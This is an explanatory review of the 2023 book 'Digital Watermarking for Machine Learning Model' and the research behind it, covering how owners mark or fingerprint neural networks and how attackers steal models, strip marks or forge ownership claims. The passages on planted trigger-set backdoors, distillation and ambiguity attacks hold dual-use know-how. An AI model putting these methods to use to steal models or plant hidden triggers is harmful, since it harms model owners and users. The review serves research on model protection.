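# "Digital Watermarking for Machine Learning Model" (2023), edited by Lixin Fan, Chee Seng Chan and Qiang Yang

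## The book, its editors and the problem of stolen models

*Digital Watermarking for Machine Learning Model*, edited by Lixin Fan, Chee Seng Chan and Qiang Yang, collects eleven chapters on how the owner of a machine learning model can prove that somebody else's model is a copy. Springer published the 225-page book at the end of May 2023. A model watermark is a secret mark that an owner trains into a model to recognise copies later.

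A machine learning model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. A computer finds the weights by adjusting them repeatedly against example data. This training is expensive because it requires a great deal of hardware, skilled staff, and data that people have gathered and often labelled by hand. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts a single training run of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, at $12 million, while *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin), a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, cites an estimate of about $40 million. Outsiders can only estimate such sums, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing compared with either figure.

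A firm that trains a model to name the animal in a photograph, and charges customers per picture, can have its model copied in at least three ways. An employee or an intruder could steal the file of weights. A customer who has licensed the file could resell it in breach of the licence. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) treats this as a separate case because the customer obtained the copy legally. A customer who never sees the file could still send in thousands of unlabelled animal photographs and train an imitation on the answers. This is known as model extraction, and *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2021) describes it as an exploitation of information that the service legally gives out. Securing the server does not prevent it, because the service has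 to answer its customers' queries. Language models are also vulnerable. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers reproduced performance close to that of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with minimal resources.

### How an owner marks a model

A watermark does not prevent model theft. Boenisch starts from the view that complete prevention may be impossible, so the owner has to identify the stolen copy afterwards and claim rights in it. This requires evidence because, as Lederer and colleagues note, the burden of proof generally lies with whoever claims the rights.

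Before releasing its animal model, the firm could take a hundred photographs of cats, put a small yellow square in the corner of each, and train the model to label them "horse". Neural networks often have more weights than their task needs, so a model can learn these odd labels and still behave normally on everything else. The hundred pictures are a trigger set, meaning secret inputs with unusual assigned outputs. When a suspicious rival service appears, the firm sends it the pictures. An independently trained model should label nearly all of them "cat", so a service that labels 95 of them "horse" is very probably running a copy. Checking for a mark by sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs is called black-box verification.

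White-box verification means checking for a mark by inspecting the model's internal weights. The firm picks some of the weights and a secret calculation that turns them into a string of ones and zeros, then adjusts the weights during training until the string matches a chosen message. To check a suspect model, the firm needs the model's file. Boenisch considers that unrealistic in many cases, because a thief who runs the copy behind a paid service has no reason to hand it over. The black-box check needs only a customer account, but a plain set of odd pictures shows only that a mark is there, whereas a string of bits can include the owner's digital signature. Boenisch points out that a mark with no tie to the owner's identity may help the owner find copies but is of little use in front of a third party such as a court.

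Anyone who proposes a mark has to show its fidelity and robustness. Fidelity is how well a protected model keeps its performance on its ordinary task, and the losses are often tiny. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Yao and colleagues' unmarked network classified 94.76 percent of the pictures correctly and their marked one 94.50 percent. Robustness, which is harder to achieve, is how well a mark survives changes to the model, such as further training or compression. Yao and colleagues took the same type of network with an older mark in its weights, a design from 2017, and trained it further on a different collection of pictures. The share of the mark's bits that they could read correctly fell from 100 to about 70 percent, where guessing would get 50. Their own mark stayed at 100 percent in this test, which they chose themselves.

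A usable check must also avoid flagging honest developers' models as stolen. Boenisch gives the extreme case of a test that flags every model, which would catch every theft but also flag every model that was honestly developed.

An owner who has already released a model, or does not want to alter it, can look for a fingerprint, an identifying pattern that can be extracted without changing the model. Researchers use the word in two senses, which causes some confusion. Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for marks that differ from one customer to the next, so that the owner can tell who leaked a copy. Sun and colleagues use it for the pattern already in the model, which is also its meaning in the book's one chapter on the subject.

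Model watermarks also differ from the watermarks that label a text or an image as machine-made. Those are placed in the output and used to check, for example, whether a news article came from a particular text generator, while a model watermark is placed in the model itself and used to identify its owner. The two overlap in one case that Lederer and colleagues describe, in which an owner deliberately marks a model's outputs so that an imitator who trains on them unknowingly produces a marked model.

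### Eleven chapters and three editors

The editors divided the book into three parts. Part I has an introduction and a chapter on verification protocols, the rules by which an owner presents proof to a third party while an adversary tries to interfere. Part II, by far the longest, is about techniques. Part III, "Applications", covers federated learning (joint training in which participants, called clients, share model updates but keep their data private) and then the owners of training data rather than the owners of models.

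| Part | Chapter | Authors | What it aims to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Lixin Fan, Chee Seng Chan, Qiang Yang | Introduction |
| I | 2 | Fangqi Li, Shilin Wang | Neural networks in general, through verification protocols |
| II | 3 | Yuhui Quan, Huan Teng | Models that remove noise from images or sharpen them |
| II | 4 | Yiming Li, Linghui Zhu, Yang Bai, Yong Jiang, Shu-Tao Xia | Image classifiers |
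| II | 5 | Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia, Neil Zhenqiang Gong | Classifiers, through fingerprints |
| II | 6 | Jie Zhang, Dongdong Chen, Jing Liao, Weiming Zhang, Nenghai Yu | Image-processing models |
| II | 7 | Kangjie Chen | Reinforcement learning models, which learn sequences of decisions |
| II | 8 | Jian Han Lim | Models that write captions for images |
| II | 9 | Zhi Qin Tan, Hao Shan Wong, Chee Seng Chan | Recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step |
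| III | 10 | Bowen Li, Lixin Fan, Hanlin Gu, Jie Li, Qiang Yang | Jointly trained (federated) models |
| III | 11 | Bowen Li, Lixin Fan, Jie Li, Hanlin Gu, Qiang Yang | Training data |

The most distinctive thing about the selection is that only chapters 4 and 5 in Part II deal with classifiers like the animal model. Lederer and colleagues found that research on model watermarks mostly addresses image classification, and Boenisch's 2021 review covered only marks for classifiers. Other tasks raise their own problems. For instance, when a reinforcement learning model plays a game, each move affects the inputs it receives next, and it may choose its moves partly at random, so a list of single inputs with single expected answers suits it poorly.

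The editors have worked on model ownership for some years. Fan is chief scientist for artificial intelligence at WeBank, an online bank in Shenzhen. Yang is the bank's chief artificial intelligence officer and also holds a chair at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Chan, a computer vision specialist, is a professor at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur. In 2019 Fan, Chan and Kam Woh Ng published a paper on passports, which are secret inputs to a model's layers without which the model performs badly. They later expanded it into a journal article with Yang. Chan's publication list at Universiti Malaya includes two more papers by the same four and other co-authors, on protecting models that generate images (2021) and captioning models (2022).

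The three editors wrote the introduction together. Apart from that, Chan co-wrote only chapter 9, while Fan and Yang wrote chapters 10 and 11 with three colleagues. According to Universiti Malaya's *Curriculum Vitae* for Chan, Chan was seconded to Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation from 16 November 2020 to 15 November 2022, half a year before publication. The secondment probably overlapped with part of the book's preparation, but Chan continued to co-author papers on ownership protection that appeared in those two years, so it may not explain the smaller contribution.

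Chapter 8 also comes from the editors' circle, although Lim is its only named author. *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell* (Lim, Chan and colleagues, 2020) had already dealt with protecting captioning models. It lists Lim and Chan at the same university, with Fan and Yang as co-authors. Universiti Malaya lists joint papers by Lim and Chan from 2018 to 2023, on subjects as different as captioning and oral cancer detection. Lim therefore almost certainly worked in Chan's group, and five of the eleven chapters come from the editors and their close collaborators.

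### The book as a reference work

Springer's page for Fan's volume describes it as the first book on using watermarks to verify who owns a machine learning model. This is probably right if "book" means a published volume, because the earlier overviews cited in the literature are articles. But it was not the first survey of the field. *Ownership Verification Protocols for Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li and Wang, 2023), chapter 2 of the book, cites a survey that Xue and colleagues published in 2021. Boenisch's review appeared in November of that year. *Watermarking machine learning models* (Lounici, 2022), a doctoral thesis, reviewed the existing techniques and went beyond image classification six months before the book was published. By April 2023, a month before the book's publication, Sun and colleagues had listed at least eight earlier surveys on protecting models.

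The surveys also compare methods better than the book does, and readers expect comparison from a reference work. Lederer and colleagues sort 36 approaches by a common set of characteristics, work out which attacks each is vulnerable to, and offer guidelines for choosing among them. Sun and colleagues cover more than 190 contributions. Chapters 3 to 10 of the book each present a method that the chapter's own authors developed and tested in experiments they designed. The firm with the animal model could learn from the book how several schemes work, in more detail than a survey has room for, but would get little help in deciding which to buy. Chapters 2 and 11 are partial exceptions. In chapter 2, Li and Wang review the general security requirements before adding their own. Chapter 11 includes a study of existing methods for tracing misused training data. Its authors report that these methods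 fail when a developer uses the data in a way its owner cannot control.

There is little evidence of how readers received the volume. A search for its title in December 2026 found pages from the publisher, libraries and booksellers, but no reviews. Yao and colleagues cite the 2019 passport paper, its journal version and the captioning paper, along with survey articles by other groups, but not the book. This is only one paper and may not reflect the field as a whole, but the choice makes sense because much of the book restates research that its authors had already published as papers. Some of those papers are free to read, while Springer charges for the chapters.

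Some of the book's gaps are visible from the table of contents. The publisher promises applications in image generation and natural language processing, but no chapter title or abstract names either field, though a captioning model does produce sentences. More surprisingly, no chapter is about law, even though the words "intellectual property" occur often. Li and Wang deal with the technical question of what makes a proof of ownership unambiguous and hard to forge, but the book doesn't answer whether a court would accept that proof or what right the owner could assert in a set of weights. Lederer and colleagues at least mention that litigation over models occurs and point to legal research on it.

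No chapter deals with large language models either. The omission is understandable, since chapters for a book published in May 2023 must have been finished some time earlier, but that April Sun and colleagues were already naming ChatGPT and GPT-4 among the expensive models that need protection. Chapter 9 covers recurrent networks, an older way of handling text, whereas modern language models use a different design, the transformer. Later work has begun to address these models. The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues, who include Gong, a co-author of chapter 5, covers the extraction of language models. Yao and colleagues put their watermark into two sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, and recovered all of it with little change in the quality of the text. However, GPT-2 is much smaller than the language models that companies now sell.

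## Recognising a copy from its weights or its answers

The firm with the animal model can look for evidence in a suspect model's weights if it can get the file. Otherwise it has to rely on the suspect model's answers, looking for ones it trained its own model to give or ones its model gives without such training.

### A message in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues presented what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. The owner picks one layer and averages its weights over the layer's filters (small pattern detectors whose order is arbitrary) to get a list of numbers w. The owner also draws a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each number in w. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each w_i by the matching entry in row j and adds the results. The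 bit is zero if the sum is negative and one otherwise.

An unmarked model read this way gives a string that agrees with the owner's message b on about half the bits. To get full agreement, Uchida and colleagues changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

y_j = sigmoid(Σ_i X_ji w_i)

E(w) = E_0(w) + λ E_R(w), where E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

The sigmoid function maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, so y_j is a continuous version of the bit that training can raise or lower gradually. E_0 is the ordinary loss. E_R grows as the y_j move away from the message, and λ, which they set to 0.01, determines how much E_R counts relative to E_0. X stays fixed, so training changes only the weights.

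This works because many sets of weights let a large network do its task about equally well, and the extra loss steers training towards one that contains the message. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into 576 averaged weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The marked classifier got 7.97 percent of test pictures wrong, compared with 8.04 percent without the mark, a difference that is probably noise. When they instead wrote the message directly into the weights of a trained network, the error had reached 10.57 percent by the time every bit was correct.

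All 256 bits survived further training, whether on the same pictures or a different collection. They also survived when the researchers set the smallest 65 percent of the layer's weights to zero, and at 80 percent only two bits were wrong. Adding a second 256-bit mark spoiled 30.9 percent of the old one in the smallest layer they tried, but only 0.4 percent in the largest. A 2017 weight mark did much worse in Yao and colleagues' later test, which suggests that survival also depends a good deal on how the further training is done.

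### Secret inputs and the odds of a chance match

An owner who relies on a trigger set has to show that a match is not luck. Suppose the model has ten classes and the owner gives each of 20 secret pictures a random label. If an unrelated model's answers are independent guesses, uniform over the ten classes, it matches any one label with probability 1/10 and all 20 with probability 10^-20. A copy may lose some of the labels, but the owner doesn't need a perfect score. Under the same assumption, an unrelated model would match 15 or more of the 20 about once in 100 billion tries.

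The assumption fails for the cats with yellow squares. All twenty pictures have the same secret label, so a model that happened to take yellow squares for horses would match every one of them through a single lucky guess. Networks that learn from similar pictures also tend to make similar mistakes. In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) altered 100 pictures by an older method and tested them on unrelated CIFAR-10 networks. Uniform guessing would have matched about 10 of the original network's labels, but one unrelated network matched 78. These pictures were fingerprints rather than a trigger set, but the same arithmetic applies. An owner is therefore better off measuring the match rate on many unrelated models than trusting the formula. Even this does not stop an accuser who picks inputs in bad faith. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and Szyller, 2023) shows that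 false claims can succeed against independent models.

Trigger sets can also fail when a thief does more than copy the file. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, trained a network to give a planted label to any picture with a white square in the corner, which it did 98.02 percent of the time. They then made an imitation by distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. The imitation gave the planted label only 3.84 percent of the time, but its accuracy was also lower, at 70.17 percent against 90.03. A thief may not need distillation, however. Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, report that even ordinary further training can remove such marks. They found that small changes to a marked model's weights can lead to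 many unmarked models, and proposed a training method that finds these models and restores the mark in them.

Trigger sets are still popular. In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) call them the primary method but criticise them as harmful and ambiguous.

### Fingerprints near the classification boundary

Chapter 5, *Protecting Intellectual Property of Machine Learning Models via Fingerprinting the Classification Boundary* (2023), takes a model's fingerprint from its classification boundary. A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, each with one label. The boundary is where regions meet and the two highest-scoring labels tie. Two animal classifiers trained separately will give a clear photograph of a cat the same label. They are much less likely to give the same label to a strange picture that lies just on the horse side of one model's boundary between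 cats and horses, because the boundary's exact position depends on accidents of training such as the random starting weights. A copy has the same boundary as the original, and modest changes to the copy shift it only slightly.

The formula and figures for this method come from Cao and colleagues' open 2021 paper, not from the chapter. To find one fingerprint picture, the owner starts from a training picture with label i and chooses another label j. The model computes a raw score Z for every label, and the label with the highest score wins. A computer then adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

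ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max_{t≠i,j} Z_t − Z_i)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The left-hand term reaches zero once j leads i by at least k. The right-hand term reaches zero once no other label scores higher than i. The search stops when both are zero, at a picture that the model labels j with i as the runner-up. The number k controls the distance from the border. With a small k, a little retraining can flip the label, so the owner may miss a copy. With a large k, unrelated models begin to agree with the label too. Cao and colleagues got the best results when j was the label that the model considered least likely for the starting picture.

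The owner repeats the search until there are 100 pictures, sends them to the suspect service and counts how many get the same label as from the original. Cao and colleagues call this share the matching rate. They tested it on copies that they had altered in six ways:

- further training of the last layer only
- further training of all layers
- resetting the last layer and retraining it alone
- resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network
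- pruning individual weights, then retraining
- pruning whole filters, then retraining

They pruned in growing steps and stopped when accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Data set | Altered copies | Their matching rates | Unrelated models | Highest matching rate among them |
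|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 80 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 80 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 10 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, any threshold between 0.09 and 0.71 separates the copies from the rest. The copy at 0.71 had lost seven sixteenths of the filters in its pruned layers, and most of the other copies matched the original on every picture. The choice of unrelated models is the most convincing part of the test, because 50 of the 80 had the same design and training data as the original and differed only in their starting weights. That is about as similar as independently trained models get. The ImageNet evidence is weaker, because the ten unrelated models there all had different designs. Cao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train more.

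The method is also fairly fast. An existing technique, which looks for the smallest change that will flip a label, separated copies from unrelated models just as well, but it took about 20 minutes per ImageNet picture, compared with about 76 seconds for IPGuard. For 100 pictures, the totals are 34 hours and a little over two. IPGuard is faster because it doesn't need to keep the change too small for a person to see.

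Cao and colleagues somewhat overstate their case against watermarks, which is that watermarks inevitably reduce accuracy and that an owner cannot add one to a model that is already trained. They cite an ImageNet model that lost half a percentage point of accuracy to a trigger set of 20 pictures, and they argue that a loss of one point would be intolerable in medicine or finance. But Uchida and colleagues' marked network lost no measurable accuracy. Uchida and colleagues also marked a finished network by training it further, and its error was 7.70 percent, against 7.66 after the same training without a mark. Fingerprints still have the advantage that, by construction, they don't reduce accuracy, so nobody has to test for a loss. They also suit models whose owner cannot retrain them, and they work even when copies are already in circulation, when a new mark would come too late. But a fingerprint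 carries no message from the owner, and anyone who holds the model file can extract one from it.

The larger gap is that Cao and colleagues did not test model extraction. They name distillation as a possible way round the method.

### A painting style as the mark

Chapter 4, *The Robust and Harmless Model Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), addresses the threat of extraction. Li, Zhu and colleagues also want to avoid trigger sets, which they consider dangerous. The details here come from the open 2021 paper, in which Li and colleagues explain that a trigger set builds a hidden link between a pattern and a label into the model that the owner releases. Anyone who discovers the pattern can use it to control the model's answers. A yellow square that makes a model label cats as horses does little harm, but the same kind of link could be dangerous in a model that reads road signs.

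Li and colleagues instead start with a style image, such as an oil painting. The owner uses a style-transfer program to repaint a tenth of the training photographs in that style, and a repainted cat keeps the label "cat". Li and colleagues call the painted look an external feature, meaning one that no picture in the original training set has. The owner releases a model trained on the mixture of painted and ordinary pictures, and keeps private a clean model trained only on the originals.

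Because the labels are all correct, the released model's answers look normal even on painted pictures. The trace is in its gradients, which have one number per weight for each picture. Each number measures how the model's error changes when that weight increases slightly. The owner computes the gradients of the released model and the clean model on the painted pictures, keeps only the plus and minus signs, and trains a classifier to tell the two models apart from them. The owner then applies the classifier to the suspect's gradients. If the suspect differs in design from the original, the owner first has to retrain a copy in a matching design.

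The result from a single picture could be misleading, so the procedure ends with a hypothesis test. Let μ_S be the probability that the classifier outputs "marked" for the suspect, and μ_B the same probability for the clean model. The null hypothesis is that μ_S is no larger than μ_B. Li and colleagues sample ten painted pictures and compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, the owner concludes that the suspect is stolen.

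On CIFAR-10, the painting method gave p-values from 10^-7 to 10^-4 for a direct copy and five subtler kinds of theft. On a 20-class part of ImageNet, they ranged from 10^-5 to 10^-3. Models that were not stolen had p-values of 1.00 and 0.99. A trigger set of white squares identified the direct copies easily, but its p-values for the subtler thefts were between 0.20 and 0.43, too high to be evidence of theft. The hardest case for the painting method was a copy of a copy, with a change of design at each step, where the p-value rose to 0.01. A more worrying hard case would be an honest developer who had also trained on painted pictures.

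"Harmless" here means that the method adds no hidden switches, though it can still lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 91.99 to 91.79 percent. But *MOVE*, the extended version of the paper (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), reports a fall from 82.40 to 80.40 percent on the ImageNet subset, four times the loss that Cao and colleagues complained of. The two versions also report conflicting results for a rival method, dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data in the suspect model. In the 2021 version, it correctly identified the unrelated CIFAR-10 model as independent, with a p-value of 1.00, but in the later version it wrongly identified it as a copy, with a p-value of 10^-31. The comparison with dataset inference is therefore less reliable than the results for the painting method itself, which barely changed between versions.

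Computing gradients requires the suspect model's file. Li and colleagues answer that a legal system would need an official body anyway, which would register every commercial model and could demand the file in a dispute, but this is a lot to assume. The extended version adds a black-box test that compares the probabilities a suspect gives for a painted picture and for the original photograph. It still identified every theft, though the CIFAR-10 p-value was a modest 10^-3 for a copy trained only on the service's labels. This test also fails if a suspect service returns labels without probabilities. Li and colleagues accept this limitation as a consequence of keeping the mark harmless, since a mark that never changes a label can't be detected from labels alone.

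### Pictures and sequences of moves as output

Chapters 3 and 6 deal with models that output pictures, so the mark cannot be a wrong class label. But a picture has far more room for a mark than a label does, and a person can look at it. According to the abstracts in Fan and colleagues' volume, chapter 3 describes a way to mark finished models that remove noise or sharpen images. The owner checks the mark through the model's outputs and can also make it visible for a human to judge. Chapter 6 is about customers who train an imitation on the pictures that a service returns. Picture outputs also allow what the survey *Overview of artificial intelligence model watermarking* calls box-free marks, which an owner can read from any picture the model has generated, without querying the model. For reinforcement learning, Kangjie Chen's chapter 7 replaces isolated input-label pairs with "temporal watermarks",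 which the owner checks over a sequence of decisions. The method is meant to work even for models that choose their moves partly at random.

### Robustness since the book appeared

In 2023, Yan and colleagues exposed a serious weakness in white-box watermarks by showing that a thief could alter a network's internal structure without changing its answers, so that the owner's secret calculation uses the wrong weights. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, tested a stronger form of the attack on nine schemes, including Uchida's, in four kinds of image network. Agreement with the owners' messages fell to between 38 and 63 percent, roughly what guessing would give, and the networks lost no accuracy.

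Jiang and colleagues then reversed the damage with a program that finds the redundant parts, removes them and restores the layout, in most cases in under a minute. Every mark returned to its earlier score. They describe the original model as optional for this repair, but it seems to be important. Without it for comparison, eight of the nine schemes stayed between 33 and 61 percent, and only one was clearly readable. An owner will normally have the original, but showing that the repaired weights match it already shows copying, so the mark then mainly adds a link to a name. The repair also does not extend through attention layers, which are central to transformers, so it is unclear how much it helps with language models.

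Fingerprints from the classification boundary have worked poorly on vision foundation models, which are large image models that other developers adapt to many tasks. In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) added a classification layer to one such model, DINOv2, so that they could apply IPGuard to it. IPGuard's detection rate was zero after further training for a new task. After pruning, it was 0.530 with a fifth of the weights removed and zero with two fifths removed. Their watermark hides a random 32-bit message in the model's internal description of each of 1,000 secret pictures. Its detection rate was 0.870 after training for a new classification task, 0.750 after training to outline objects, and 1.000 after either amount of pruning. The watermark test flagged neither of two unrelated models.

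The inventors ran these tests themselves, and the tests put IPGuard at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues designed it for classifiers that keep their labels, and a model that has learned a new task may no longer have the old labels to match. They also retrained their pruned networks and discarded any that had lost much accuracy. Still, people ordinarily use a foundation model by adapting it to a new task, so a fingerprint that does not survive this is of little use to the model's owner.

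For language models, Chistyakova and Pautov cite "instructional fingerprinting", which Xu and colleagues published in 2024. Despite its name, the method is closer to a trigger set, since the owner trains the model to answer a secret instruction with a fixed text. A chance match is much less likely with free text than with a choice among ten labels, because an unrelated model would rarely produce one particular odd sentence. It is harder to say whether the fingerprint would survive further training. Developers routinely train language models further before selling them, and none of the tests by Cao, Li, Jiang or Chistyakova and their colleagues included a language model.

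## Forged evidence and the use of secret keys

Suppose the firm with the animal model inspects a rival's copy and finds its own mark intact. The rival can forge a second mark that shows up just as clearly in the same model, then accuse the firm of theft. Forging a mark for an existing model so that two parties can claim it is called an ambiguity attack. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) proposed passports to counter such attacks, and chapters 8 and 9 of the book build on its argument.

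### Why a robust mark is not enough

The argument's starting premise is that robustness does not prove ownership. A mark may survive further training and compression, but so may a forged one, and then nobody can tell from the marks who trained the model. Image watermarking researchers had made the same point years earlier.

Fan, Ng and Chan then argue that forgery is always possible when a model's ordinary performance does not depend on the mark. In Uchida's scheme, the owner fits the weights to a secret matrix and a message. A forger can look for another matrix that gives another message from the same weights, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Many such matrices exist, because each row contains hundreds of numbers and has to produce only one correct bit. Trigger sets have the same weakness, since a forger can fit the pictures to a finished model.

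Fan and colleagues tried both forgeries on CIFAR-10 networks. Their forged 256-bit marks, like the real ones, passed the check 100 percent of the time, even after further training on other image datasets. The forgery took 50 seconds, about 2.5 percent of the original training time, and required no training data. Forged trigger sets took about 5 percent of the training time and also matched completely. After further training on CIFAR-100, the network still gave the planted labels to 27.8 percent of the forged pictures and 25.0 percent of the real ones, so comparing their robustness would, if anything, have favoured the forger.

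They conclude that a model's performance should depend on the mark. If a model works properly only with the owner's secret, a forger has to find a substitute that passes the check and also keeps the model accurate. Fan and colleagues state this as a proposition that nobody can forge a mark if every forged secret reduces accuracy by more than an agreed limit. The proof is one sentence long because the proposition assumes almost everything it is meant to establish. Experiments are needed to show whether any real network meets the condition.

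### How passports work

In many image networks, each filter in a layer produces a channel, which is a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. The network multiplies each channel by a scale, γ, and adds a shift, β. Normally these are learned numbers in the model's file. A passport layer instead computes them from its filter weights W and two secret inputs, P_γ and P_β, which together form the passport:

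γ = Avg(W * P_γ), β = Avg(W * P_β)

The star stands for convolution, or sliding the filters across the input, and Avg reduces each filter's responses to one number. Training adjusts W so that the filters work well on photographs and also turn the passport into useful scales and shifts. A wrong passport produces wrong scales and shifts, so the later layers receive signals they were not trained to handle.

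The signs of γ also encode a signature. During training, the owner adds the penalty Σ_i max(γ_0 − γ_i b_i, 0), where b_i is +1 or −1 according to the desired bit and γ_0 is 0.1. The penalty is zero once every γ_i has the right sign and is at least 0.1 away from zero. Eight signs encode one character. For example, − + + + − + − − represents 01110100, the ASCII code for "t". A layer with 256 channels can therefore hold 32 characters.

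Fan and colleagues describe three ways of deploying a passport.

| | Customers receive the passport | Owner keeps the passport | Owner keeps the passport and adds a trigger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 15 to 30% | 100 to 125% | 100 to 150% |
| Extra computation in use | about 10% | none | none |
| How the owner checks a suspect | The passport that runs the model also identifies its owner | Inspects the weights and inserts the passport layers | Queries the service first, then inspects the weights |

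Only the first arrangement stops a thief who has the file but not the passport from using the model. But every customer holds the passport, so a customer who resells the file can resell the passport with it. In the other two, the owner trains the network to work both with and without the passport, and customers receive the version that works without it. A stolen copy then works normally, and the passport matters only once there is a dispute. Only the first arrangement therefore protects the model before any lawsuit, although Fan and colleagues present passports in general as doing so.

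On CIFAR-10, AlexNet (an older image network) classified 90.91 percent of the pictures correctly with its genuine passport, against 91.12 percent for an unprotected version. With a random forged passport, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A serious forger would search for a better passport. When Fan and colleagues gave the forger the original training data and used a computer to search for good scales and shifts, accuracy reached 84 percent on AlexNet and 70 percent on ResNet-18, a deeper network. They then set the permitted drop in accuracy at 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18. These limits exclude the forgeries already tried, but a better search might still succeed.

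### Keys in a network's memory

Chapters 8 and 9 apply the idea to recurrent networks, which keep a kind of memory by passing a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step of a sequence to the next. According to their abstracts, the methods in both chapters train a model to perform badly when someone presents a forged key. The formulas and scores below come from the authors' openly available papers, not from the chapters.

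For captioning, Lim and colleagues first tried the 2019 passport on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. They scored the output by CIDEr-D, which measures agreement with those captions. The passport lowered the score from 94.30 to 84.45, and a forged passport scored nearly as high, at 83.00. Their own method turns a text chosen by the owner into a key, a list of plus and minus ones, and multiplies the hidden state by it at every step. A variant adds a key instead. A wrong key disturbs the hidden state before each new word, and the captions become very short or repeat themselves, as in "a man and a man and a man". They also moved the signature from the weights to the signs of the hidden state, because a thief can scramble a signature in the weights by reordering the network's channels, without changing any output.

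Tan, Wong and Chan (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, used a key that is itself a sequence, such as a sentence. The network processes the key alongside the real input and computes a gate from it at each step:

gate_t = sigmoid(W_i k_t + b_i + W_h h_(t−1) + b_h)

Here k_t is the key at step t, h_(t−1) is the key's hidden state from the previous step, and the W and b terms are the network's existing weights. The gate multiplies the hidden state of the real input. The gates are mostly close to 1 with the genuine key, so the memory passes through almost unchanged, but many are lower with a counterfeit key, and the network loses information at each step.

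| Task and data | Measure | Unprotected | Genuine key | Forged key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, MS-COCO, multiplied key | CIDEr-D | 94.30 | 91.60 | almost halved by a key 75% similar to the real one |
| Captions, MS-COCO, added key in a stronger model | CIDEr-D | 111.13 | 101.93 | 84.33 |
| English to French, WMT14 | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 29.33 | 29.15 | 13.62 |
| Sorting questions by type, TREC-6, LSTM network | % correct | 87.88 | 86.21 | 75.78 |
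| Sorting questions by type, TREC-6, GRU network | % correct | 88.48 | 86.79 | 83.76 |
| Handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, SeqMNIST, LSTM network | % correct | 98.38 | 98.18 | 18.37 |

On Flickr30k, a smaller photograph collection, the multiplied key lowered the captioning score from 41.80 to 40.17 when it was genuine.

The protection varies a great deal with the task. A counterfeit key ruins the digit reader but lowers one question sorter's score by only three percentage points, a loss a thief could easily accept. Tan and colleagues observe that errors build up over a sequence, and the questions had at most 30 words, while a digit has hundreds of pixels. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the translated sentences were shorter still. Perhaps a model can still pick the right label out of six after damage that would spoil a whole sentence. The abstract of chapter 8 calls a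 captioning model with a forged key "unusable", which is also too strong. In a third captioning design, a forged key lowered the score from 101.87 to 90.53, not far below what Lim and colleagues' basic model achieved without protection.

Tan and colleagues also argue that a counterfeit key makes theft pointless, but they trained all the models in these tests to work with or without a key. The translation model scored 29.11 with no key, so a thief would have no reason to present one.

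Neither method fully prevents ambiguity. Tan and colleagues found that an attacker could train a second key into a stolen model while the first still worked. They leave full protection against this to future work and rely on the signature to settle such cases, reporting that changing 40 percent of its signs reduced the translation score to 2.27. But Lim and colleagues considered an attacker who knew the whole training procedure and retrained the captioning model with a new key and a new signature. Only about 68 percent of the old signature remained readable, where guessing would give 50 percent, and the caption score fell by just two points. They accept that this makes it hard to publish a protected model openly.

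### Forged passports and a repair

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, which appeared in March 2023, two months before the book, showed that a network can work well with a passport very different from its own. Chen, Tian and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that classified 94.70 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with its genuine passport, and retrained its scales starting from other patterns of signs. Accuracy stayed close to 94.70 percent, although only about 60 percent of the signs matched the original, not much above the 50 percent expected by chance.

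That test used all the training data, which few thieves would have. Fan and colleagues had found that ordinary further training rarely changes the sign of a scale, so Chen and colleagues added a small trainable network that made such changes easier. Using less than 10 percent of the training data, they forged passports that gave accuracy within two percentage points of that obtained with the genuine passport. The attacker needed the model's weights but not the original passport. This removes the main support for the 2019 argument, at least for the image networks they tested, because a model may need a suitable passport to perform well but not necessarily the owner's.

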